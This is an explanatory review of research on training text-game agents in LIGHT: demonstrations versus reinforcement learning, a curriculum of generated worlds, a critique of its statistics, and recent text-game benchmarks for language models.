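|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 54% | 11% |
| 60 | 400 | 85% | 59% |
| 80 | 200 | 95% | 35% |
| 100 | 0 | 95% | 55% |

A few dozen demonstrations helped the model a great deal. Without any, it needed 5,000 practice games to win 88 percent of the simple games, and it still won only 12 percent of the harder ones. The lab recommended combining 60 demonstrations with 400 practice games. But on the harder games, that mixture beat demonstrations alone by only four percentage points in a test of 100 games, and the mixture with 80 demonstrations did much worse than either. The results strongly support using demonstrations, but they don't establish the best ratio of demonstrations to practice games.

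In LIGHT, by contrast, reinforcement learning alone did far better than cloning alone for the Scratch agent. One likely reason for the difference is that the later model already knew a lot of English before it saw a demonstration. The Scratch agent had to learn what words meant from the game, and 1,800 training demonstrations were apparently too few for that.

The lab also found that pre-training on the wrong data can be worse than none. When it first trained a model on demonstrations from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, the model's performance in TextWorld collapsed during reinforcement learning. This resembles the General encoder's poor result in LIGHT, but mismatched data can't explain the Light encoder's result, because that encoder was pre-trained on data from LIGHT itself.

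In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), agents that search for information ended up about equally accurate with or without demonstrations. The demonstrations mainly made training more stable, since agents without them sometimes broke down during training and produced garbled commands.

Success on new tasks in a familiar setting is also weak evidence of success in other settings. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained language models with reinforcement learning in one environment and tested them in four others. Training a small model in ALFWorld raised its success rate there from 13 to 92 percent, but its scores elsewhere rose by only about 5 points on average. The 2021 test quests all came from LIGHT, so the agents' scores are evidence only about new quests in the same game.

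## Does training on generated worlds help with unfamiliar quests?

Most LIGHT quests require a character to get an object, or to hit or hug someone. Ammanabrolu and colleagues suspected that this imbalance limited their agent, which might learn a general way to complete common kinds of quest but only memorise the few examples it saw of rare ones. Prabhumoye and colleagues had already found that their agents did better on kinds of goal that appeared more often in training.

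In the 2022 study, the researchers built software that generates new worlds and quests, and trained agents on pools with a growing share of rare quests. The best agent reached both its act goal and its speech goal in 37.3 percent of the test quests, compared with 30.3 percent for the best agent of 2021. However, an agent that only practised existing rare quests more often made more than half of this gain, and all the new agents trained for longer than those in the 2021 study.

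### How the software generates a world

The software first picks a random character from the LIGHT-Quests training set. A retrieval model then chooses the character's most likely location. BART, a language model that generates one text from another, produces a short motivation to suit the character and location. A second BART model uses all of this to generate the actions that fulfil the motivation, including the goal action.

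At this point, the quest may mention things that the world does not contain. In an invented example, a blacksmith who wants to get a sword needs one somewhere nearby. Three more retrieval models fill in the world by adding a second character, four neighbouring locations and a set of objects for each location. The characters can walk between the five locations in the finished world.

The researchers tested each model on LIGHT material it had not trained on. The retrieval models placed the crowdworkers' choice among their top ten candidates 54 percent of the time for locations, 56 percent for objects and 65 percent for characters. For the two BART models, the researchers measured how much the wording overlapped with what people had written, on a scale from 0 to 1. Goal actions scored 0.763 and motivations 0.488. The researchers noted that a goal action is often just a shortened version of the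 motivation, which makes it easier to predict. The lower scores are not necessarily a problem, because a character such as a blacksmith could plausibly have many motivations and be in many locations.

Whether an agent can complete the quests matters more. The researchers reported that 89 percent of the generated quests were achievable, but did not explain how they measured this. Their appendix describes a rough check of whether the noun in a motivation or goal exists in the generated world. Between 91 and 94 percent passed, depending on the pool. This check can't detect every impossible quest. For example, "eat the knight" would pass in any world that contains a knight.

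More quests may have been impossible for the agent because its list of actions came from the human demonstrations. If the software invented a quest to get an object that no demonstration had involved, the agent had no action for picking it up. The paper does not say whether the 89 percent figure takes this into account.

### How rare quests become a curriculum

The researchers sorted quests into types by the first verb in the motivation. They measured how uneven a pool is by n, the number of quests of the most common type minus the number of the rarest type. A lower n means a more even mix with a larger share of rare quests, which the researchers treated as more difficult.

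The following invented pool has 300 quests and only three verbs:

| Pool | "get" | "hug" | "wear" | Share of "wear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 80 | 20 | 7% |
| n = 64 | 132 | 100 | 68 | 23% |
| n = 16 | 108 | 100 | 92 | 31% |
| n = 2 | 101 | 100 | 99 | 33% |

In this example, the total stays the same and only the mix changes. The researchers also kept the number of generated quests the same in every pool. Most of the change in the example's mix happens in the first step, and the pools with n = 16 and n = 2 are almost the same.

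The first verb is an imperfect guide to what a quest requires. In the researchers' example, the motivation "to acquire a sword" is paired with the action "get sword". Unless the researchers merged synonyms, which they do not mention, "acquire" and "get" would count as different types, although they are the same action in the game engine. The dragon who wants to recover a stolen egg would presumably have a "recover" quest, but the goal action is to hit the knight. A rare verb can also describe an easy task.

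Each agent trained first on the original quests, then on the pools with n = 64, 16 and 2. It moved to the next pool after 2.5 million interactions, whether or not it had mastered the current one. The researchers ran 16 copies of the agent in parallel according to the main text, or 32 according to the table of settings, and each copy had 10 million interactions in total.

### The results

The researchers compared the generated curriculum with two alternatives. The first used the same sequence of increasingly flat quest pools but built them by oversampling rare quests in the existing data, so the agent met the same ones repeatedly. The second generated new worlds but chose the characters, locations and objects at random, which could put a desert next to a swamp, and then wrote motivations to fit.

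The test was the same as in 2021. The table shows the share of quests in which the Adaptive and Scratch agents reached each goal.

| Training quests | Adaptive: act | Adaptive: speech | Adaptive: both | Scratch: act | Scratch: speech | Scratch: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 0.420 | 0.330 | 0.303 | 0.418 | 0.118 | 0.103 |
| Oversampled rare quests | 0.473 | 0.358 | 0.344 | 0.460 | 0.145 | 0.138 |
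| Random worlds | 0.335 | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.263 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| Generated worlds | 0.506 | 0.382 | 0.373 | 0.477 | 0.163 | 0.155 |

Training on generated worlds gave the best results in every column, while training on random worlds gave worse results than using no curriculum. Adaptive's most notable improvement was on act goals. In the 2021 study, pre-training had hardly changed how often the agent completed its quests, but with the generated curriculum Adaptive completed about half of them.

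The researchers wrote that Adaptive took more advantage of the curriculum than Scratch did. Adaptive's combined score rose by 7.0 points and Scratch's by 5.2. But Scratch started from a much lower score, so its gain was proportionally larger, at half of its starting score compared with less than a quarter for Adaptive.

### How much did the generated worlds contribute?

Adaptive gained 7.0 points on combined goals when trained with generated worlds. It gained 4.1 with the oversampled curriculum, which used only existing quests, so generating new worlds added 2.9. In a typical run, this means Adaptive completes about 64 of 211 quests without a curriculum, 73 with oversampling and 79 with generated worlds. Scratch gained 5.2 points with generated worlds and 3.5 with oversampling.

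A difference of six quests is not large for three runs, especially since the scores had standard deviations of up to 2 points. The researchers said that all pairwise comparisons were statistically significant but did not name the test. That can't be true of every pair in their table, because two of the Scratch scores are identical. Still, generated worlds beat oversampling on all three measures with both encoders, so the advantage is probably real, though small.

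The comparison with no curriculum is less reliable. All six of its figures match the 2021 paper to the third decimal place, and the 2022 paper does not say that the researchers ran this baseline again. The 2021 agents had 32 million interactions in total, while the 2022 agents had at least 160 million, and ten times as many per copy. Some of the 7.0 points could therefore come from longer training. This problem doesn't affect the comparisons among the three curricula, which all had the same amount of training.

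The researchers also trained agents on one pool at a time for the full 10 million interactions, which helps show how much the longer training mattered. The figures are for both goals together.

| Training quests | Adaptive, oversampled | Adaptive, generated | Scratch, oversampled | Scratch, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only n = 64 | 0.312 | 0.330 | 0.097 | 0.107 |
| Only n = 16 | 0.317 | 0.359 | 0.099 | 0.112 |
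| Only n = 2 | 0.321 | 0.357 | 0.111 | 0.112 |
| Whole curriculum | 0.344 | 0.373 | 0.138 | 0.155 |

The oversampled pool with n = 64 comes closest to a rerun of the baseline, because it contains only existing quests. With it, Adaptive scored 0.312, against 0.303 for the 2021 agent, and Scratch did slightly worse than before. So longer training alone probably explains little of the gain, although the different mix of quests could have hidden some of the effect of longer training.

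The results from single pools also cast doubt on the researchers' explanation of why the curriculum worked. They wrote that changing the mix of quests brought "no significant gains" by itself and that agents need pools of steadily increasing difficulty. This fits Scratch, which improved by less than one point on any single generated pool. But Adaptive gained 5.6 points from the generated pool with n = 16 alone, which is four-fifths of its total gain and more than it got from the whole oversampled curriculum.

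The results also do not show that the order of the pools matters. An agent that went through the whole curriculum trained on four different pools, including the original quests, so it had more variety than an agent that trained on only one. Training an agent on all four pools shuffled together would have separated the effect of variety from that of order, but the researchers did not report such a test.

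### Did the agents improve on rare quests?

The researchers wanted to help the agent with rare kinds of quest, but they reported only overall scores. The test quests come from the same dataset as the original training quests, so most of them presumably also involve getting, hitting or hugging. The agent could have gained several points by getting better at these common quests alone. A breakdown of scores by verb would have shown whether it also improved on rare ones.

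The imbalance in the test also makes the result a little surprising. The researchers argued in their conclusion that training data should have the same distribution as the test data, but a flattened pool matches a lopsided test less well than the original quests do. Varied quests may have forced the agent to read the motivation instead of guessing a common action, which would help with every kind of quest. The published results fit this explanation but don't test it.

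The speech scores need more caution, because the generated quests have no human demonstrations and the agent can earn only the Dungeon Master's half of the speech reward. The size of that reward normally depends on the length of the demonstration, and the researchers do not say what they used instead.

Adaptive still reached the speech goal more often, in 38.2 percent of quests compared with 33.0 percent without a curriculum. But for up to three-quarters of its training, the Dungeon Master was the only source of speech reward, so some of the improvement may come from learning what it rewards. The curriculum of oversampled quests, which could keep their demonstrations, raised the speech score by about half as much.

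### Why did random worlds fail?

In another experiment, the researchers mixed randomly generated quests with those from the normal generator and trained agents on the full curriculum. The figures are again for both goals together.

| Share of random quests | Adaptive | Scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.373 | 0.155 |
| 20% | 0.369 | 0.143 |
| 40% | 0.330 | 0.109 |
| 60% | 0.293 | 0.093 |
| 80% | 0.269 | 0.062 |
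| 100% | 0.207 | 0.017 |

Making 20 percent of the quests random barely hurt Adaptive. At 40 percent, both agents still did better than with no curriculum but worse than with oversampling. If a generator often produces incoherent worlds, repeating human-written quests might therefore work better.

The researchers concluded that random worlds were more diverse but less coherent, and called this "spurious diversity". Their counts support the claim about coherence but not the one about diversity. The fully random pools contained about as many different characters and objects as the normal ones, roughly 2,530 in each case. The motivations in the random pools used fewer different words, about 320 compared with 440, and fewer different three-word phrases.

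Lack of coherence is a better explanation. In the fully random pools, the noun in the motivation existed in the world only 11 to 30 percent of the time, so an agent probably spent much of its training on quests it could not complete. But these rates may not be reliable. For the pools with 20 percent random quests, the reported rates are 10 to 17 percent, but they should have been above 70 percent if the other 80 percent of quests came from the normal generator. A rate that high would also fit the good results of agents trained on those pools.

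### Unfamiliar text games today

Researchers now usually test large language models on text games without training them on the game first. In *TALES* (2025), Cui, Yuan and colleagues, including Ammanabrolu, brought together 122 games from five collections. Programs generated four of the collections, which include cooking tasks, household chores and school science experiments. People wrote the games in the fifth, Jericho, for other people to enjoy. The models received almost no instructions and had 100 steps per game.

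OpenAI's o3, the best overall model on the results page for Microsoft's *tale suite*, scored between 88 and 100 percent on the four generated collections but only 15.7 percent on Jericho. This is partly because many Jericho games are long, and even a perfect player could earn only 57 percent of the points within 100 steps. But the models also lost track of where things were and repeated actions that had already failed.

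These scores can't be compared with those from LIGHT. TALES scores a player's progress through a game, with points for reaching milestones or finishing a task. A LIGHT quest usually needs a single goal action, and the agent must also speak in character to a partner who responds. Some of the TALES games may also be familiar to the models. Cui and colleagues strongly suspected that several models had been trained on transcripts of people playing *Zork*, although those models still didn't finish the game.

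Other tests with longer limits or more help gave higher scores. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) allowed models 500 steps in each of 25 classic games and let them return to earlier points. GPT-5 reached 37.8 percent of the necessary milestones on its own and 70.0 percent with the games' official hint booklets. In *Playing With AI* (2026), no chatbot scored more than about 75 of the 350 points in *Zork*. In *Meta-TTL* (2026), an agent's instructions are revised after each attempt at a game, and its score in *Balances*, which was not part of its training, rose from 10 to 25 points over six attempts.

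All these scores are probably out of date. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments that are not text games, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100 percent for GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Scores also depend heavily on the software around the model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9 percent when the software also preserved its reasoning between requests. In TALES, the researchers discarded the reasoning after every step, which may have lowered the scores.

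There is less evidence from new text games. *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* reports on a ten-room dungeon that its author wrote from scratch as a private test, so it is unlikely to be in models' training data. The player must find three keys and work out how to use a rotating room. Claude Opus 5, running in the author's software, was the first model to solve it.

### How researchers generate training environments now

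Generating training environments has become its own research field. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods into two groups. In symbolic synthesis, explicit rules such as program code define the environment, which makes it easier to check whether an agent has succeeded. In neural synthesis, a neural network simulates the environment's response to each action. The LIGHT generator has elements of both, because neural networks choose the contents of each world but a conventional game engine runs it.

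Many curricula now adjust the difficulty of tasks as the agent improves, because training can become unstable when tasks are too hard for a model and stops helping when they are too easy, as Li and colleagues explain. The LIGHT curriculum instead followed a fixed schedule and ranked quests by how rare they were, not by how often the agent failed them.

Checking the quality of generated environments remains difficult. Li and colleagues found that researchers have established ways to test whether an environment works correctly, but have done much less to measure its diversity, complexity or how closely it resembles the situation it is meant to represent. The LIGHT researchers had the same difficulty explaining why random worlds failed, and relied on little more than word counts and a search for missing nouns.
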